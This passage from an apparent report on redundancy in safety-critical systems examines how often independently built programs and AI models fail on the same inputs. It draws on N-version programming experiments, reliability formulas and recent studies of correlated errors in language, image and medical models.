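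The criticism is strongest for tests and thresholds, the main subject of *Lost in Vagueness*. The existing international work covers the same topics. The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with assessing the robustness of neural networks, and its third part, a draft listed in DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), adds statistical methods. A provider could complete all of these assessments without having a backup to switch to when the model fails.

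A generic standard could do more for redundancy than for thresholds. It could require every provider that relies on a second channel to name the failures that channel is meant to cover, run both channels on the same test cases and count the cases that both get wrong, and rehearse switching from one to the other. These requirements could be the same in every sector, but a benefits office and a press manufacturer would need different limits on joint errors.

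## When does redundancy make an engineered system safer?

Joint errors need a limit because they largely determine how much a second channel helps. For hardware, engineers can estimate this benefit with simple formulas. For software, most of the evidence comes from experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The extra versions helped, but much less than the simple formulas predict.

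### Independent channels

Suppose the detector on a metal press misses a hand one time in a hundred, so its probability of failure is p = 0.01. (A real press needs a far better detector.) The manufacturer adds a second detector and connects both so that either one can stop the press. An accident now happens only if both miss the hand. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses, the probability that both miss is p² = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

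Engineers call this arrangement one-out-of-two because one working channel is enough. It also causes more false stops. If each detector stops the press for no reason in 1% of cycles, the pair does so in almost 2%, and operators who keep losing time may start looking for ways to bypass the guard.

With three detectors, the press can follow the majority. This two-out-of-three vote fails if exactly two detectors fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

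3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.0003

The vote misses three times as many hands as the one-out-of-two pair, but false stops drop to 0.03% of cycles. It therefore suits systems where stopping is costly or dangerous, and systems where neither error is the safe one. The employment agency, for example, can't always choose the higher of two conflicting scores, because if too many files move to the front of the queue, nobody gets priority.

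Voting helps only if each channel is right more often than not, since above p = 0.5 the majority does worse than a single channel. The formula also leaves out the voter, the device that counts the votes. If the voter fails once in a thousand times, the whole system fails about 1.3 times in a thousand, and most of that remaining risk comes from the voter, which is not duplicated.

### Shared causes

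Real channels are seldom independent. Both detectors may depend on one power supply, or the same technician may have miscalibrated both. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 allows for this with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a channel's failures that hit all the channels at once. The model treats the rest as independent, so the failure probability of the pair is roughly:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

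If β is 10%, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. The pair fails about eleven times as often as it would if the channels failed independently, and shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the total. Adding a third detector, with any one of the three able to stop the press, would remove less than a tenth of these failures. Cutting β to 5%, perhaps with separate power supplies, would remove nearly half. Under this model, a designer who already has two channels should usually reduce their shared causes of failure before adding a third.

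Joint failures of good equipment are too rare for most engineers to measure β. IEC 61508 instead provides a checklist covering factors such as physical separation, differences in technology and maintenance practice, and converts the score into a value of β. For sensors, this gives values from about 1% to 10%. These values are expert estimates and apply to random hardware failures. For design faults, the standard prescribes preventive development methods, which get stricter as the risk rises, instead of calculating a failure rate. If two identical channels contain the same design fault and receive the same input, β for that fault is effectively 100%.

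### An identical backup: Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, carried two inertial reference units, computers that work out a rocket's orientation and movement from its gyroscopes and accelerometers. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup, with the same hardware and software.

About 37 seconds after ignition of the main engine, the software in the active unit tried to convert a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. The value exceeded 32,767, the largest number that format can hold, no code handled the error, and the unit shut itself down. The rocket's main computer could not switch to the backup, because the backup had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered, broke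 up and destroyed itself.

The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly and never produced such a large value. On Ariane 5 the calculation had no use after lift-off. The designers had made the unit shut down on any such error because they were thinking of random hardware failures, which an identical backup can cover. The fail-safe shutdown and the backup both worked as designed, but the same error shut down both units and the rocket was lost. According to the official inquiry, the units could have kept supplying their best estimates instead.

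### Separately written programs

The obvious remedy is to give the backup different software. In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program from one specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority output, so the method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

Industry adopted the idea in a few critical systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Some supporters also argued that each version would need less testing, because voting would catch the errors that testing missed, and one suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

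Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption behind software redundancy that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not filter out faults the programs had in common. All 27 programs then ran on the same one million test cases. Each case required 241 outputs, and a program failed if it crashed or if any output differed from that of a heavily tested reference program.

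Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. To check whether the failures were independent, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate the probability that no program or exactly one would fail on a test. The remaining probability, multiplied by the million tests, gives the number of tests on which two or more programs should fail if failures are independent. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, puts that number at 127. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed together.

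One program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 tests, when their separate failure rates imply about two, so a common teacher doesn't explain the shared failures. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification either, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. Four of the programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for only one of the two angles at which they do. This second mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231.

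### The critics and the reply

Avižienis and three of his former students at UCLA criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics mainly complained that the students had followed a casual process, with no required development standards and too little testing, so the experiment had not tested N-version programming. Knight and Leveson replied that the average program failed on only 0.07% of cases, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they concede that the UCLA test cases may have been deliberately hard. The students had also done their own testing before the 200 tests, which were only an entry check. More testing might not have helped much, since Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs found that even extensive testing was unlikely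 to reveal the faults behind joint failures. Test writers probably overlook the same unusual cases as programmers do.

The critics also thought the task was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in UCLA's later study. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA document was longer because it specified algorithms and even intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ. This is a problem for anyone building a voting system, because the versions must be similar enough for their outputs to be compared.

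The critics said that UCLA's later study had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 that its programmers removed before acceptance. But quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input, which defeats voting. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether the programs failed independently. A NASA project with 20 programs did test for independence and also rejected it.

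The reply is convincing on independence. The remaining objection, which Knight and Leveson had raised themselves, is that the experiment used a single small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of professional experience, and a different process might produce fewer shared failures. Their critics had no data showing that it does.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that a difference in difficulty between inputs is enough to cause shared failures, even if the teams don't copy each other or read the same textbook.

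Call the difficulty of an input θ (theta): the share of all the programs that teams might write which would fail on it. If two teams work entirely separately, the probability that both programs fail on that input is θ × θ = θ². To get the probability for an input chosen at random, average θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. With E for "average" and Var for the variance, which measures how much θ differs from input to input, the result is:

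P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The term E[θ]² is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Inputs in any realistic task vary in difficulty, so two separately written programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The effect can be very large. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, each causing half of all possible versions to fail, and the other 98% cause no failures. The average failure probability is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, the same as for the press detector. Both versions fail with probability 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005, fifty times the 0.0001 expected if their failures were independent. If one version has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other version has a 50% chance of failing too.

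A majority vote of three gains nothing in this example, because on a hard input each version fails half the time, and so does the majority. The table compares the three cases, all with channels that individually fail 1% of the time.

| Arrangement | Independent failures | 10% of failures shared | 2% of inputs defeat half of all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two channels, either is enough | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.005 |
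| Majority of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.01 |

If 60% of versions failed on the hard inputs instead of half, voting would make the system less reliable, because the wrong answer would usually win. Eckhardt and Lee also constructed a milder case, in which no more than a tenth of the versions fail on any input. Using five versions then reduces failures about a hundredfold, but an engineer who assumed that versions fail independently would have predicted a reduction of more than 100,000 times. To get below one failure in a billion, the system would need seventeen versions instead of five.

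The versions in the algebra could be trained models instead of hand-written programs. At the employment agency, they could be all the models that suppliers might train, and the hard 2% could be people on strings of short contracts. Only measurement can show whether real models behave this way. The result is an average over all the pairs that teams might produce, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Nobody can work out θ in advance for a new task.

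### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same general way. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, each method has its own difficulty for every input, and the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

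The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair is then more reliable than it would be if the two failed independently.

In the earlier example, the 2% of inputs that are hard could instead differ between the two methods. If the two sets don't overlap, the versions never fail together. If a quarter of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, both versions fail with probability 0.00125. That is a quarter of the probability for two versions from the same method, but more than twelve times what it would be if failures were independent. To match independence, the methods could share no more than one in fifty of their hard inputs.

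This is the best argument for pairing a camera with a light curtain on the press. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that different sensors don't guarantee independence, because designers may make related mistakes in the signal-processing software. They see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. In the Knight and Leveson data, the covariance between the two universities was positive.

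Using different development methods does not always make a redundant system more reliable. If method B is much less reliable than method A, a pair with one version from each can fail more often than two versions from method A. The result that favours mixing methods holds only for systems in which one correct channel is enough. Littlewood and colleagues report that with majority voting, a mixture of equally reliable methods can do worse than a single method.

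### What diversity is still worth

Redundancy can still make a system more reliable when its components don't fail independently. In the 1986 experiment, single programs failed about 700 times per million tests on average, and majority votes of three programs failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the votes would have failed about once. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about seventeen, compared with the several hundred predicted by the simple formula. These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

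AI has now made extra versions much cheaper to write. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs had the same geometrical fault. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The fault appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

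Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but more than half of the original average came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other versions reliably outvoted that program. Voting was much less effective against the circle fault. The worst three-version systems still failed on 419 tests, about as often as a typical program with that fault. Voting seems to protect well against one unusually poor version, but not against a mistake that many versions share.

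*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Voting among three versions of a program achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. The share fell below 30% when all the versions came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. These percentages exclude problems that nearly every model solved or failed, so they may not apply to easier or harder work.

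A second version may still not be the best use of the money. Littlewood and colleagues expect two different versions to be substantially more reliable than two copies of one, at least in a simple protection system where either channel can trigger the shutdown. They are less sure that two ordinary versions are better than one very good one, or that the gain outweighs the added complexity in systems that have to vote. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers. Those conversations catch mistakes in the requirements, which all the versions would otherwise inherit.

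Whatever the design, a provider has to measure how often its channels fail together, because it can't calculate this from their separate failure rates. The number of tests needed depends on the target. Littlewood and colleagues' figures imply that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 uses requires about 4,600 realistic tests without a failure, while a rate of at most one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Testing for the failure rates that aviation demands would take far too long, and Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence there either. A benefits office has a more modest target and could easily collect 4,600 past applications, but it would have to establish the right answer for each one because the original decisions may be wrong.

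## Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Separately developed AI models often make the same mistakes. When two language models both answer a question wrongly, they pick the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance, and image classifiers with quite different designs fail on many of the same images. The overlap varies widely between tasks and between pairs of models.

### How to measure shared error

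Two models agree on a case when both are right or both are wrong. Accurate models agree most of the time even if their errors are independent, so the agreement rate alone is a misleading measure of shared error. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). At 50% accuracy, independent models agree on only half. An agreement rate of 82% is therefore a strong sign of shared error at 50% accuracy, but no sign of it at 90%.

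*Beyond accuracy* (2020), a study of image classifiers, introduced a measure called error consistency that allows for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree if their errors were independent. For the two 90% models, it is 82%. If they actually agree on 91% of cases, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong in 5.5% of cases instead of the 1% expected with independent errors. For two equally accurate models, κ equals ρ (rho), the correlation between their errors, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0.

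Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which keeps the formula but calculates agreement from the probability each model gives to each possible answer. Two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options therefore also count as nearly identical, although their top answers differ.

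A third approach is to count how often both models choose the same wrong answer among the questions they both get wrong. This excludes agreement on correct answers, but it doesn't show how often both models are wrong. It's also useless for yes-or-no decisions, where two wrong answers are always the same.

For a backup, what counts in the end is how often both models fail. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split this rate into two terms:

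P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates. The first term is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is what correlation adds. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and ρ is 0.36, both are wrong in 4% + 5.8% = 9.8% of cases.

With three or more models, the correlations between each pair's errors don't determine how often a majority vote will be wrong, as Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. For example, three models might each get two of four applications wrong. In one arrangement, all three are wrong about the first application, and each is wrong alone about one of the others. In another, each pair is wrong about a different application, and all three models are right about the fourth. Any two models share exactly one error in both arrangements, so the correlations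 are zero in both. A majority vote gets one application wrong in the first arrangement and three in the second.

Chen prefers to measure the share of cases that every model gets wrong, because no method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on those. This share limits what a combination of models can achieve. A vote can fall well short of that limit, as the four applications show, so a provider that plans to use a vote has to test it directly.

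### What language models get wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both answer a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. They used two public collections of test results and one of their own. In the first public collection, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the second, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

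For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones. Between models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This is the most relevant result for a CV filter, though people can reasonably disagree about who suits a job.

The random-choice comparison slightly exaggerates how similar the models' mistakes are. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, and an examiner may have written one of them as a trap, so even unrelated models that both answer wrongly would pick the same option more than a third of the time. But this doesn't explain why more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors in all three datasets. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. When they sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared only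 models from different developers within each group, CAPA rose with accuracy.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) shows how shared mistakes can cancel much of the benefit of a better model. In the study, three copies of a model each tried to predict how a teammate in a cooperative task would behave. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. When one copy was wrong, all three were wrong about half the time for the weaker model and about four-fifths of the time for the stronger one.

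Shared errors can also harm people when the models belong to different organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers picked at random, an applicant would miss every interview about 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate, but applying to employers that used different models helped rejected applicants much less than one might expect.

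*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models make the same mistakes.

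That conclusion is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 0.75, and the vote beat that average by almost ten percentage points and outscored 11 of the models. It lost to the best model partly because all votes counted equally, including those of the two weakest models, which scored below 0.6. Correlated errors also lowered the vote's score, but the score alone doesn't show by how much.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. This is almost no evidence of knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

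In Chen's study of 67 models from 21 providers, the answer format affected how often every model failed on the same question. On 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, there was no question that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, they all failed on ten. On 330 open-ended mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. These counts are small and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that nearly all models on the market fail on some of the same inputs.

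A correct answer in the pool is of little use unless the system can identify it. Chen tested four ways of predicting the best model for each question. The most successful achieved 9% of the possible gain, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### How many independent votes is a group of models worth?

The *effective number of independent votes* expresses the cost of correlation in a single figure. If n errors each have variance σ² and every pair correlates at ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The number of independent errors whose average would have the same variance is:

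effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.77, or about 1.3.

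The correlation of 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Because the outcome is the same for every forecaster, two who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. Spiro compares the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research and may not involve similar questions.

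In another respect, the formula overstates how much averaging helps, because it covers only the variation in errors. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. Their average forecast is therefore 11 points too high, and adding more models with the same bias would not remove that error.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

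All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. Nine models with the same accuracy but independent errors would almost never all give the same wrong answer. If the employment agency sent cases to a case worker only when the models disagreed, it would miss every error of this kind.

The table applies the formula to several correlations. The 0.59 comes from a study of numerical estimates, described below.

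| Correlation between errors | 3 models | 9 models | 30 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (middle of the range for human forecasters) | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 (Kohli's language judgements) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.59 (numerical estimates, different models) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 (Spiro's forecasts) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because an error is a wrong label in one study and a distance from the right number in another. The formula works best for averages and is only a guide for votes, since groups with identical correlations can vote very differently.

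Shared errors are harmful only where one model is supposed to cover for another. Suppose the agency uses one model to check eligibility and another to judge urgency, and each is wrong 20% of the time. An application goes wrong if either model fails, which happens in 36% of cases if the errors are independent and in 20% if they coincide completely. If the second model is instead a backup, an application goes wrong only when both fail, which happens in 4% of cases if the errors are independent and in 20% if they coincide completely. Beaumaster and Schrater use the same numbers to argue that a system's accuracy can't show whether correlation will help or hurt it.

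### Image and medical models

Many high-risk systems analyse images or measurements instead of text. *Beyond accuracy* compared human observers with sixteen image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The classifiers' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were, so combining such classifiers might help less than hoped, according to the study.

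More recent designs haven't removed the problem. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested how well ten types of model classified the pixels of a hyperspectral image, which records many more wavelengths of light than an ordinary photograph. Their accuracy differed considerably, but the average overlap between two models' misclassified pixels was 0.47, and it rose to 0.54 among the best four. In one run, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, nearly all of them in two of the classes, so no vote among the models could have corrected them.

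In medicine, *CANDOR* (2026) examined encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to classify. It identified the images that each encoder places among images with a different label, and checked whether pairs of encoders misplace the same ones. The overlap was greater than chance for 655 of 660 pairs on chest X-rays, and for all 268 pairs on other medical images such as mammograms and skin photographs. For photographs of birds and aircraft, it was greater than chance for about half the pairs, which is roughly what unrelated errors would produce. These counts show that shared failures are common in medical imaging, but the overlap may be small, because any amount above chance counts.

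*Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, a UK screening study, found by contrast that four algorithms identified only partly overlapping sets of future cancers. Many cancers were found by only one of them. A second algorithm could therefore help, but all four still missed many of the same cancers. When each algorithm flagged the highest 1% of its risk scores, the best caught 8.3% of the 1,225 future cancers and the worst 3.8%. Even if no two had caught the same cancer, the four together would have missed nearly three-quarters.

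### Why models fail on the same inputs

A shared origin is the easiest cause to recognise. Companies often build new models on existing ones, and Kim and colleagues found that models with the same developer or base architecture agreed more often on errors. Among the 349 models, sharing a developer and sharing an architecture each added about seven percentage points to a baseline agreement of 40%. Most of the overlap therefore remains when the models have different developers and architectures. Public information about a model's origin may also be incomplete. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

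Shared training data is another likely cause. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that training an image classifier on a restyled version of ImageNet had a larger effect on which images it got wrong than switching to a different network trained on the original pictures. One explanation is that all flexible models learn the same shortcuts from the data, such as recognising an object by its texture. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) found that image classifiers with more learned features in common shared more errors, although some pairs with few features in common also made the same mistakes.

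Models may fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them, a cause of joint failure that Eckhardt and Lee described for software. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of test results that Kim and colleagues had used. When they accounted for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

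Kohli, by contrast, found that difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the nine models' actual vote and a vote by independent models, or 14% with a finer scale. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among human annotators, while Jo and colleagues inferred it from the models' own results, so a question that many models fail counts as hard even if people find it easy. This weakness showed when Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models. The measured similarity between those models vanished because the calculation attributed their shared errors to question difficulty.

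This dispute affects the choice of remedy, but not how often two models fail together. If an application is hard because the form lacks essential information, another supplier's model will also do poorly on it. If it is easy for people but hard for the models, a differently trained model or a case worker might get it right.

A wrong answer key can make models appear to share an error, because every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Among the Colombian questions that nearly all the models missed, one had an option reading "thirty percent (10%)", and others depended on a document the models had never received. The opposite problem, a test that hides shared errors, is more worrying for the agency. If it tests its models on the same kind of overly strict past decisions that they learned from, it will count their shared mistakes as correct.

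Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, checked how much of the models' shared error came from mistakes in the answer key. They asked 15 fairly small models to estimate quantities for 529 questions, many times each. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%. A general tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones typically explained 17% of each model's repeatable error. The rest could come from similar training text or from the questions themselves, but the experiment couldn't separate these two causes.

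Fortuna and Bertalanič also split a model's error on a question into a part that repeats on every attempt and a part that varies. The repeated part accounted for 91% of the variance in a typical model, so averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by less than 2%. Answers from different models were less correlated, at 0.59, but thirty of them were still equivalent to only 1.7 independent answers.

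A provider without reliable answers to check models' outputs against can still detect some shared errors by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which was true. If both models accept both statements, they have both wrongly accepted the false one, and the provider can tell this without knowing which one it is. The check misses shared errors that involve no contradiction, such as when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

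### When combining models helps

Many of the results conflict because some studies compare combined models with their average member and others with their best. A combination usually scores above the average and often below the best, as the Colombian vote did. Chen found that across all 455 possible trios from a group of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average ten percentage points below the trio's best member on hard questions and two points below on easier ones. The models differed in ability, so two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

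When Chen chose models of similar accuracy, answers from three different models scored 2.7 points higher on average than three answers from the best single model. On a mathematics test where the models' errors were more strongly correlated, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a mix of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used copies of one of those models, but it did no better than the team of copies of the best model.

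Combining components can also help when they judge a case differently. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* used more than 300,000 mammograms from the United States and Sweden. No single algorithm outperformed US community radiologists, but combining the best algorithms with one radiologist's assessment gave higher specificity, meaning fewer false alarms among women without cancer. This is stronger evidence for pairing software with a doctor than for pairing two algorithms.

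Buying from a second supplier gives less protection than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that labelled each claim true or false based on a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims labelled true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

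By their formula, two models that are each wrong 20% of the time fail together in 9.8% of cases when the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Switching families, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, would reduce joint failures to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 15% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them further, to 6.8%. Better models tend to have more correlated errors, but the correlation would have to rise to about 0.46 before joint failures were as common as they are after switching families.

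Gorbett and colleagues found that the share of false claims accepted by both models in a pair ranged from 0.5% to 29% across the pairs and datasets they tested. The difference between same-family and cross-family pairs is tiny compared with that range. A provider choosing a backup will learn more by running the candidates on its own cases than by checking who made them.

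## Can redundant models be built to fail differently?

Developers can make models less likely to fail on the same inputs, but the easiest changes have the least effect. Retraining the same network from a different random start leaves most shared errors in place. Using a different architecture helps somewhat more, and using different training data helps more still. Adding a second source of information, or a channel that doesn't learn from data, should help most, although fewer experiments have tested either. None of these methods makes errors independent, so a provider still has to measure how often its channels fail together and decide what the system does when they disagree.

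### Training models differently

Developers usually get several models from one design by building a *deep ensemble*. They train the same neural network several times on the same data, each time from different random starting values, and average the outputs. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) cites earlier findings that such ensembles keep their accuracy on unfamiliar data better than other approaches, though with limits. Averaging reduces only the mistakes that depend on the random starting values.

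Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models that judge which of two answers is better. When two judges differed only in the random seed used in training, their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second copy added only about a tenth of an independent vote to the panel.

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 image classifiers, mostly of similar accuracy, to find which changes make models fail most differently. They counted how often exactly one model of a pair was right. This happened least often when the models differed in their random start, and increasingly often when they differed in training settings, architecture, training objective and data, in that order. Combining a standard classifier with 76.5% accuracy and a very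 differently trained one with 75.5% gave 83.4% accuracy. Some models had also specialised, with the standard one doing better on nature and one trained on other data doing better on human-made things. The most dissimilar pairs tended to differ in both data and objective, so data alone may not explain the difference.

To get different data for a second model, the employment agency could have experienced staff decide a few thousand old applications afresh. A model trained on those answers might avoid the old strictness about gaps between jobs. Another supplier's copy of the same past decisions would not be different enough.

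Developers can also penalise similarity directly during training, though with disappointing results. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, studied nearly 600 ensembles and found that rewarding disagreement helped small networks but harmed large ones. Large networks are already right and confident about most inputs, so they can disagree on those inputs only if some of them give worse answers. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, penalised similarity between the networks' internal representations instead of their outputs, which raised accuracy and slightly reduced shared errors.

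Abe and colleagues also found that mixing architectures helped slightly, but much less than using more powerful models. But they judged each ensemble by its averaged prediction. A provider that wants the system to stop when its models disagree cares more about how often all the models are wrong at once, so the ensemble with the best averaged prediction may not be the best choice.

### Giving models different information

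*N-version machine learning* applies the old idea of separately written programs to trained models. Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, proposed varying the model, the input or both. If two models process the same input, they fail together at the rate

P(both fail) = α × f

where f is the error rate of the more accurate model and α is the share of its errors that the other model also gets wrong. If both models fail on 20% of inputs and α is 50%, both fail on 10%. One model could instead look at two photographs of the same scene. If it fails on the second photograph in 40% of the cases where it failed on the first, both attempts fail 8% of the time. Using two models and two photographs brings this down to about 5.5% under Machida's assumptions, still above the 4% that independent errors would give.

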